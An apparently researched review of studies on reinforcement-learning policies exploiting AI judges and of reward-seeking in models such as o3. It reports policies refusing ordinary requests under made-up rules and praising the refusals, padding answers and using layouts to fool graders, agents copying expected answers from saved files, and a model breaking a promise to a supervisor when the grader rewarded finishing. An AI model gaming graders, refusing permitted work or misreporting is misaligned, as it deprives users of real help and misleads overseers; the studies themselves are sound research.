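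The transfer results show that a stronger judge can be a poor gold measure. Zhou's 14B judge would have marked most of the policy's wrong answers as correct.

All of these results come from small policies. Wang's had at most 1.5 billion parameters, Wong and colleagues' had 4 billion, and Zhou's largest had 14 billion. Wang's judges also gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, unlike the judges that leading laboratories describe using. The wider literature has similar limits. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few went beyond 32 billion parameters, and most used mathematics. The survey found no training studies of judges that grade long agent tasks, where a judge can't check the work by solving a short problem.

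## Stronger judges on open-ended tasks

Short stories and medical advice have no answer key, so researchers usually use a stronger model's scores as the gold measure. If the policy learns to exploit that model's mistakes too, the scores will show an improvement that didn't happen.

### A large model in place of people

Later studies follow the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human comparisons was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model chose the better answer in each of 90,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then trained a policy against each smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

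The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Except very early in training, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is how far training has moved the policy from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities). α sets how fast the policy improves, and β sets how fast exploitation eats into the improvement. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height there is β times that distance.

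Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the score peaks later, at 1.79 when d is 4.5. But the score eventually falls for any β above zero, so in this formula a larger reward model delays exploitation without preventing it.

More training data for the reward model also helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). If it were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by only 40%. They picked the best of many sampled answers and did not train a policy, so the result may not carry over exactly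 to trained policies.

Later work replaced these reward models with judges that can reason, and some of it added rubrics or a panel of gold judges. These changes matter because Gao and colleagues named three limits of their design: the gold model might share the small model's mistakes, their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and the gold model's choices might differ from what people want.

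A stronger judge could therefore lead to any of three outcomes, which look different in the measurements:

| Outcome | What the gold measure shows | What would reveal the remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The policy exploits fewer errors, of the same kinds | Quality follows the judge's score more closely | Comparing individual verdicts |
| The policy's answers fool the gold measure too | Quality appears to rise | Reading the answers, or using an unrelated judge |
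| The judge applies the written criteria correctly, but they leave something out | Quality appears to rise, if the gold measure uses the same criteria | Comparing answers without the criteria |

### Judges that score without reasoning

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores. Some of these fine-tuned judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

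The judges that didn't reason had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, and the policies exploited all of them. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained with, but their gold scores were falling by the end. With larger judges, gold scores generally peaked higher and started falling later, as Gao and colleagues' formula would predict.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies, but neither stopped policies from exploiting the 14B judge. The first was to penalise one policy for moving away from its starting point, which they tried at four different strengths. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty did no more for the gold score than stopping training early. The second was to give the 14B judge a rubric for each request, written by the gold judge. The policies exploited the 14B judge even though the rubrics made its scores agree more closely with the gold judge's.

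### Judges that reason first

Results looked much better with the 4B and 8B judges that reasoned. The gold scores rose along with the training judge's scores, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. From these scores alone, a developer would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read about a hundred answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B judge. The policy was refusing ordinary requests by citing a rule it had made up, and it added text praising the refusal as correct. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, and the gold judge gave the refusal 9 out of 9.

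The gold judge's instructions already told it to treat answers crafted to win a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, including to target this pattern specifically, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. GPT-4.1 scores the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing a model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The Llama policy scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder requests, many of which are about software and mathematics.

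Another Llama policy did even better after training with an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard requests, almost level with o3. Its answers included made-up requirements that they met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the user's request, which gave the policy an advantage over the competing model.

These results are the clearest evidence that a policy can learn answers that both the judge and the gold measure score too highly. They resemble Zhou's finding that other judges also accepted wrong mathematics answers learned against one judge, but here there was no answer key to reveal the failure. Benchmarks with an AI judge can also miss milder exploitation. When Wang and colleagues planted a preference for self-praise in a judge, the policy scored 23.7 on a test of instruction-following, compared with 33.3 after training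 without the planted preference, but its Arena-Hard score was slightly higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5.

Not every policy trained with a reasoning judge learned such an effective trick. Liu and colleagues' two Qwen policies did much worse on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, gold scores rose and then fell, though less sharply than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

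### Did the judges inherit the gold judge's blind spots?

Liu and colleagues gave the successful reasoning judges an unusual advantage by training them, before any reinforcement learning, to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They also trained other reasoning judges only by reinforcement learning on the scores. Policies exploited those judges, earning higher scores from them while the gold judge's scores stayed low.

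The table compares several of the judges. Agreement is how closely a judge's scores matched the gold judge's before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect. "Ordinary exploitation" means the policy scored well with its own judge but badly with the gold judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Result of training policies with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Ordinary exploitation |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Ordinary exploitation |
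| 4B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 85.1 | Ordinary exploitation |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Ordinary exploitation |
| 8B, imitating brief reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Ordinary exploitation |
| 8B, imitating medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better gold scores, but generally below those in the next two rows |
| 4B, imitating long reasoning | 85.9 | High gold scores |
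| 8B, imitating long reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | High gold scores |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge poorly predicted the result of training with it. The judge with the highest agreement was exploitable in the usual way. Training with the 4B judge that imitated long reasoning led to high scores from the gold judge, even though its agreement was lower than that of either 14B judge. The two 4B reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than a point, yet training with them had very different results.

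One explanation is that the judges copied the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. A weakness that a policy found in one of these judges would then also be a weakness in the gold judge. This would explain why exploits of the other reasoning judges did not raise the gold score.

Another explanation is that the imitating judges were harder to fool. They may have rejected the crude tricks that worked on other judges, so the policy scored high only after finding a trick that could fool many models. The policy's success against GPT-4.1 supports this, since no judge had learned from GPT-4.1. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so they may share weaknesses. Liu and colleagues could have distinguished between the explanations by training a judge to imitate another company's model and checking whether policies trained against it still fooled gpt-oss-120b.

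Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective, meaning that the policy trained with it scores highly with the gold judge. In the case they examined most closely, the policy got its high scores by refusing to do the work, so the finding gives developers little reason to expect better answers.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got nearly the opposite result with creative writing. Their gold judge was a 32B Qwen3 model trained on Reddit users' votes for stories. It chose the better of two stories without reasoning, and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, from 0.6B to 14B, to predict its choices. The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size, but policies trained against judges that answered immediately reached higher peak gold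 ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

With 4B judges and a 4B policy, for example, the policy's Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, peaked at 961 with the judge that answered immediately and at 803 with the judge that reasoned. With the reasoning judge, the rating had dropped to 501 by step 460. Versions of the reasoning judge with less training sometimes produced better policies than later, more accurate ones.

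How the researchers trained their judges helps reconcile the two studies. Like the judges that failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment, Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges never saw example reasoning. In each study, the most successful judges were those whose training best matched how the gold judge worked. Liu and colleagues' best judges imitated the gold judge's reasoning, while Raychev and colleagues' best judges answered immediately, as their gold judge did.

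This pattern might mean that similar judges pass on the gold judge's preferences more faithfully, or that they share its errors, so that exploitation goes unnoticed. Raychev and colleagues caution that their ranking depends on the gold judge they used, and a limited check with a different one was inconclusive. Neither study shows which kind of judge leads to writing that people prefer. Both found some benefit from larger judges, and in Raychev and colleagues' study the benefit continued even when the judge was larger than the policy.

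### Errors in applying a rubric

A rubric lets researchers check a judge one criterion at a time. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. Their gold standard was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any disagreement between the judge and the panel came from how they applied the criteria.

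Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just started giving the policy credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If all three panel members reject the one weighted 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. If even one member accepts it, the rate is zero. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower bounds.

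| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise without the policy finding more exploits, because it also rises when the policy gains fewer deserved credits. If the policy gains 15 deserved credits and 10 undeserved ones, the rate is 40% with equal weights. If it later gains 10 undeserved credits again but only 5 deserved ones, the rate is 67%. Part of the increase under the weak judge may have occurred because the policy stopped genuinely improving. The panel's average score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising.

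Results diverged similarly on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

A larger policy did not make the problem noticeably worse. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with 14B and 32B policies under the weak judge, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues had also found that a 6B policy exploited its reward model about as much as a 1.2B policy did.

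The strong judge gave about a seventh as many undeserved awards as the weak one. Before training, its false-positive rate was about half the weak judge's in medicine and just over a quarter of the weak judge's in science. Errors were counted differently before training, but the comparison suggests training widened the gap between the judges.

Both judges made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. Of 53,447 undeserved credits, 36% were for answers that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion, and 35% were for points the answer implied but didn't state. The other 29% were for answers that were on a related topic but didn't make the required point.

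This is the best evidence from open-ended tasks that a stronger judge can leave fewer of the same failures. But it covers only failures that all three panel members detected. AI models also sorted the failures into broad categories, which could hide finer differences.

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how well the models agreed with medical and scientific experts, using separate sets of about 3,200 verdicts per field. On macro-F1, a measure of agreement, panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100, and their unanimous rejections scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, so this comparison gives little reason to trust the panel over it. Some of the panel's rejections, which covered 15% to 28% of new credits, may have been mistakes. We'd also expect ordinary disagreement between graders to produce a steady rejection rate, but the upward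 trend under the weak judge is harder to explain that way.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without a stronger model, when a policy had stopped improving. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As the policy learned to follow the rubric, the probabilities with and without it moved closer together. With the weak judges, they stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The method can't detect anything the rubric leaves out, because it uses the rubric as its standard.

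### What the rubric left out

The most serious problem was that the panel's preference reversed when it stopped using the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from before and after medical training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

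They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded the policy for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% was on being correct or avoiding something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

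The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of presence criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers also contained more false claims. When the policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt, it tended to make more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The number of false claims may therefore have risen because the policy made more claims overall, rather than because it became less accurate per claim.

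A stronger judge could not have fixed this by applying the same rubric more accurately, because the panel, the strongest grader in the study, also preferred the worse answers when given the rubric. HealthBench had the same weakness as a gold measure, because it uses rubrics too. On its questions, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, but without rubrics the panel preferred the original policy on 57% of the prompts where both comparisons had a clear winner.

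The overall rating still fell less with a stronger judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. If the strong judge's remaining errors had little effect, the weak judge's mistakes caused more than half of the decline under that judge, and the rubric caused the rest. But each configuration had only one training run, so the exact split is uncertain.

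In the comparison without the rubric, the models' instructions also favored certain answers. The models had to rate conciseness and relevance, pay special attention to factual errors, and prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. Those standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they penalize what the policy had learned to do. A patient who wanted thorough information might have been less critical. Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask doctors or patients which answers they preferred. They describe the link between the rubric's structure and the decline as a correlation, and suggest testing it by changing the weights or adding criteria for what to avoid.

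Rubrics with gaps don't always do this much harm. Gupta and Joshi report that in another experiment, incomplete rubrics reduced performance only gradually. Random gaps may do less harm than gaps that, like these, all encourage the same fault, in this case length. How developers write the rubric also matters. In a comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had a reference answer and 32.0 when they did not.

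### Could a rubric have stopped the refusals?

The same model, gpt-oss-120b, was the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' study and the strong training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. It gave full marks to unjustified refusals in one study, but the other doesn't report this. The rubrics may explain the difference. A refusal contains almost none of the facts that a medical rubric requires, so even a judge that considered the refusal justified would have had to mark most of the criteria as unmet. If so, the rubrics' emphasis on including things, which led the policy to pad its answers, would also have discouraged it from refusing.

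Liu and colleagues' test of rubrics doesn't settle this, because they gave the rubrics only to a judge that didn't reason. Training length is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues' gold scores jumped after 700 to 1,000 steps, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' main medical run with the weak judge ended at step 475. Steps in the two studies are not directly comparable, but the policies trained with rubrics may not have had time to find a trick that fooled the panel.

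## Evidence from working training runs

Most of the runs described so far were experiments on judges. Developers also find exploitation in runs meant to produce a useful model, as Li and colleagues may have done with their coach. Developers' reports of such runs show that exploitation can happen when nobody has planted a flaw or deliberately picked a weak judge. The reports are a poor guide to how often it happens, because developers rarely write about runs where nothing went wrong and can only report the exploits they noticed.

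### A layout that fooled GPT-4o

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in a project to teach models to decline unanswerable questions. Su's team trained each of four models with four different mixes of rewards, for 16 runs in all. On general-knowledge questions from the HotpotQA collection, GPT-4o gave the model being trained 1 if its answer matched the correct one and 0 if it didn't. GPT-4o also marked answers to questions from SimpleQA, a collection the team kept out of training and used to track progress.

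In one run, which trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, GPT-4o marked about 5% of the SimpleQA answers correct for the first 400 steps. Within a few hundred more steps, that share rose to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs had a similar jump.

Su checked whether 150 answers from the end of training contained the correct answer or its main words. GPT-4o had marked 31.3% of them correct, but only 6.7% passed this check, slightly fewer than the 8.0% before training. By this check, 85% of the answers that GPT-4o accepted were wrong. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the earlier peak.

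Testing a policy on new questions can reveal that it has memorised its training questions, but not that it has learned to fool the judge, if the same judge marks the answers. Repeating the grading wouldn't have revealed this either. When GPT-4o graded the same SimpleQA answers five more times, it marked between 32% and 34% correct each time.

The policy had learned a distinctive layout. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a made-up "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. To test whether the layout was responsible, Su had GPT-4o rewrite answers in a more structured format without changing their content, then grade them again. Su repeated the test using a newer OpenAI model to rewrite the answers. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct.

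| Answers | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, before training | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| SimpleQA, after HotpotQA-only training | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| HotpotQA, before training | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| HotpotQA, after HotpotQA-only training | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

GPT-4o seems to favour structured answers. But structure alone raised the original model's SimpleQA score to only 17–20%, so the policy had probably learned something else as well, and the made-up context is an obvious candidate. The test also assumes that the rewriting model changed only the structure. A model that knew more than Qwen3-4B might have corrected a few answers, and Su doesn't report searching the rewritten text for the correct answers.

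Su's team then replaced the judge's long instructions, which included worked examples and rules for edge cases, with five lines telling it only to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. Su reports no exploitation in "many more" configurations since. The shorter prompt may have prevented it, but 15 of the 16 original runs had shown no such jump under the old prompt. If each run had a 1 in 16 chance of going wrong, the probability of seeing only clean runs would fall below 5% after 47 runs. The team also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a milder exploit could go unnoticed. Su doesn't report repeating the original run with the old judge, which would have shown whether the exploit was a fluke of that run.

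Su's post gives a failure rate of one run in 16, and few case reports give a rate at all. It can't be used to estimate how often judges fail in general, because the failure prompted Su to write the post.

Su's policy wrote fluent answers, but even leading proprietary models can accept answers with no content, as *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* found.

### Instructions tuned to a judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) lists eleven kinds of failure from several months of running systems that review contracts and assess code. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that scored better. One rewrite adopted the judge model's preferred vocabulary and received far more approvals without improving the system's work.

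Other failures began outside the judge. In one case, the optimising model replaced a code judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. This default happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's own scores, reducing the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the placeholder. A person reviewing the results caught the mistake.

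In another case, agents found saved result files on their computer and copied out the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in a test on contracts, compared with 68.1% without the files. The perfect score revealed the copying, because one case was impossible to pass honestly. Its author had mistakenly listed an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. A stronger judge would not have prevented the copying, because the copied answers were the expected ones.

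Wahi also tried to improve the code judge, which was too generous. It gave a service that never released the memory it used 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. It also praised code that silently discarded every error, calling it defensive. Wahi measured how often the judge's ratings exactly matched reference ratings for 54 directories of code. Four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, rather than after, raised exact matches from 23 directories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%), but that was only three more than the judge had matched with its original instructions.

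After tuning on 15 of the directories, the judge matched the human ratings for 12 of them (80%), but with the same instructions it matched only 28 of the ratings across all 54 (51.9%). If it repeated its 12 matches in the full test, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of that drop may come from the reference ratings, because experts rated only the first 15 directories and a model tuned to their ratings supplied the rest. No policy exploited the judge here, but a developer who had tested it only on the directories used for tuning would have started training with far too much confidence in it.

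Wahi warns against using the list to estimate how often these problems occur, since it records ones that came up during other work. The closest figure to a rate comes from about 50 rounds of optimisation, in which automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. An AI reviewer had approved six of the 13, which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

### A reward that favoured goblins

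OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit in several of the company's released models to a single reward for a playful, "Nerdy" personality. An AI judge is a plausible source of that reward, because such a personality would be hard to score with a simple program. But OpenAI doesn't say whether an AI model produced the reward, so this isn't a confirmed case of judge exploitation.

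After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Answers using the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other answers. OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks and found that the personality reward gave higher scores to those that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

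One mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless, so a judge with no memory of other answers would have little reason to object. The habit also spread beyond the answers that earned the reward. During training, mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy personality as with it. Developers reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, and OpenAI found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward too late for that model, which had started training before the cause was found.

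Exposure, a pattern's frequency multiplied by its acceptance rate, predicted which planted flaw a policy exploited first. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar calculation for a model's ordinary training. If a behaviour appears in a share π of attempts, with an average advantage Ā, each batch strengthens it by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training set-up. A behaviour found in 2% of attempts with an average advantage of 1.0 therefore gets the same push as one found in 10% with an average advantage of 0.2. Unlike exposure, this formula takes account of how well the alternatives score.

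The report compares predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. It found that frequency and advantage together predicted how behaviours would change more accurately than frequency alone. The formula works the same way for any source of reward, so this result supports the reasoning behind exposure but doesn't show anything specific about AI judges.

### Habits and reward-seeking

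Every case so far could be a learned habit. Training happened to reward headers or goblins, so the policy produced more of them, without needing any representation of a judge. A more capable policy might instead infer what its judge rewards and act on that.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind of behaviour *reward-seeking* and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its actions on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be any automated scorer, including an ordinary program.

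The two kinds of policy respond differently when a developer changes the judge. Suppose a new judge marks down answers with headers. A policy with a habit will keep writing headers until further training removes it. A reward-seeking policy could drop them as soon as it learned of the change, then look for something else that the new judge overrates. A more accurate judge would still improve the policy's work, because a high score would more often require a good answer. But fixing individual flaws in the judge would not remove the policy's strategy of looking for them.

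Outputs alone often can't show whether a model is deliberately addressing a judge or repeating a habit it learned in training. Liu and colleagues' policy refused requests and then praised its own refusals, which looks deliberate but could be such a habit. Written reasoning gives more direct evidence. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

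A model can also take its grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests the model was using that representation.

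### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

A reward-seeking model should behave differently if its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested this by training two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. For example, one set might state that OpenAI's code grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones, while the other states the reverse. Python treats the two kinds as equivalent, so neither choice makes the program better. If the first copy uses more single quotation marks than the second, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of users'.

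Each set contained roughly 9,200 documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. They described what the grader and its rival preferred, but not how any AI model behaved, so the model trained on them couldn't copy an example. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognised that it was being tested.

The rival preference was necessary because models took one authority's wishes as evidence of what another wanted. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

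The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method generally identified which of these each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the extra training moved it towards users without fully reversing that preference.

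They then applied the method to four checkpoints from one o3 training run, all taken before any safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies on different combinations of coding styles and authorities, and gave them 14 kinds of coding task. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of its rivals. This increase was clear in two of the four main tests, but results were mixed in the other two. Preferences in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less.

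Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents stated | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; leadership prefers honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; leadership prefers finishing the task | 24% | 9% |
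| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both cases, even when this meant acting against OpenAI's leadership. It already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks didn't make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty, however, made it much more honest. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, also showed a much larger difference at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

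Later checkpoints might have sided with the grader more because they absorbed the documents better, or because they reasoned for longer and were more likely to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and several other explanations, and concluded that none adequately explained the results. The change was also smaller in conflicts without the grader, which is evidence against the first explanation.

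The experiment shows a tendency in o3 that would make exploitation easier to adapt to a new judge. It doesn't show that o3 exploited an AI judge, because the grader in the documents was an automated code grader and the coding styles didn't affect quality.

Training a model to cheat may strengthen the same tendency. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests showed an average difference of 86 percentage points in favour of the grader on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, which had also learned to cheat, the difference rose only from 2 points to 15. How far learning a narrow exploit leads to a general tendency to favour graders therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

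The o3 result comes from a single training run. The first reported attempt to reproduce it on another model, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), compared published versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always makes a model more reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the finding about o3, since the models and their training differ.

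### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

One possible reason for such differences is the variety of tasks in training. Suppose a run has 10,000 attempts at one kind of task. The agent then gets up to 10,000 chances to practice a trick that works only on that kind. If the developers spread the same attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, the agent gets at most 100 chances to practice each such trick. Working out what a grader will check is useful on all 100 kinds, so the agent could still practice that up to 10,000 times, if practice on one kind helps with the others.

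Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to help researchers compare and test qualitative arguments such as this one.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a simple mathematical model of the argument about variety to predict that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or relies on skills specific to the task. The approach that scores better becomes more common, and the policy improves at each approach with practice. In simulations, reward-seeking could become dominant even if it was very rare at the start, but the rarer it was, the more varied the training had to be.

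That result assumes that reasoning about reward gives the policy an advantage on average, and that this skill carries over between tasks at least as well as the alternatives do. The post also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a policy that reasons about reward, an assumption it calls "probably pretty unrealistic".

In a further objection, one reader pointed out that the model includes no penalty for reasoning about reward, although a policy that already does a task well may gain nothing from thinking about the grader. Another noted that arithmetic also works across many tasks and isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of understanding what a user wants, and varied training could favour that over reward-seeking, especially if the judge is accurate enough that good work and high scores nearly always coincide.

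The o3 results don't test the prediction, because the checkpoints came from different stages of one run and so differed in amount of training. A direct test would hold the amount of training constant and vary the number of task types. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar test, which is to teach a small model some reward-seeking, train copies of it on task sets of different sizes, and see whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting level when the set is larger.

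## Judges that remember, audit or change during training

Most of the judges described so far had no memory of past evaluations, were not told that their scores trained a model, and did not change during training. Developers can change each of these separately, by giving the judge a log of past scores, telling it what the scores are for, or revising its instructions or weights during the run.

### A coach that reads the training history

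Li and colleagues' coach scored regression work higher than classification work. They propose an "agent-as-a-coach" that would read the training history and look for patterns in its own scoring. If it found that regression actions had averaged 1.2 points more than classification actions, it would check whether its scoring was creating an imbalance. It could also use tools to compute statistics over past scores, run an agent's code or inspect the agent's saved files.

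The coach would also plan what to reward. Early in training, when many runs crash, it would give high scores to runs that finished, even if their predictions were mediocre. Once the agents finished reliably, it would put more weight on quality, and if reliability fell again, it would go back to rewarding completion.

Li and colleagues think this would be easy to build, because their coach's prompt can already include extra data such as the success rate in each epoch. They estimate that a training run on mathematics makes 3,000 to 10,000 calls to the coach, and an agent's output can be about 4,000 tokens long. The outputs alone could reach 12 to 40 million tokens, which is too much to fit in the prompt, so the coach would have to rely on statistics, samples or summaries.

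They left the testing to later work such as *Agent-as-a-Coach*. The experiments below instead give the record to a second model, which audits or revises the scoring but does not assign the scores.

### What a record reveals

A story that opens with a striking sentence about the smell of rain may deserve 9 out of 10. But if 900 of the last 1,000 stories open with the same sentence, the policy has probably learned that the judge gives stories with that opening high scores, whatever the prompt asks for.

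In a creative-writing experiment, Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy with a 4B judge that answered immediately. When the policy reached its highest rating from the gold judge, 94% of its stories opened with the same line. The gold judge saw only two stories at a time, so it could not take into account repetition that would bother a reader who wanted several stories.

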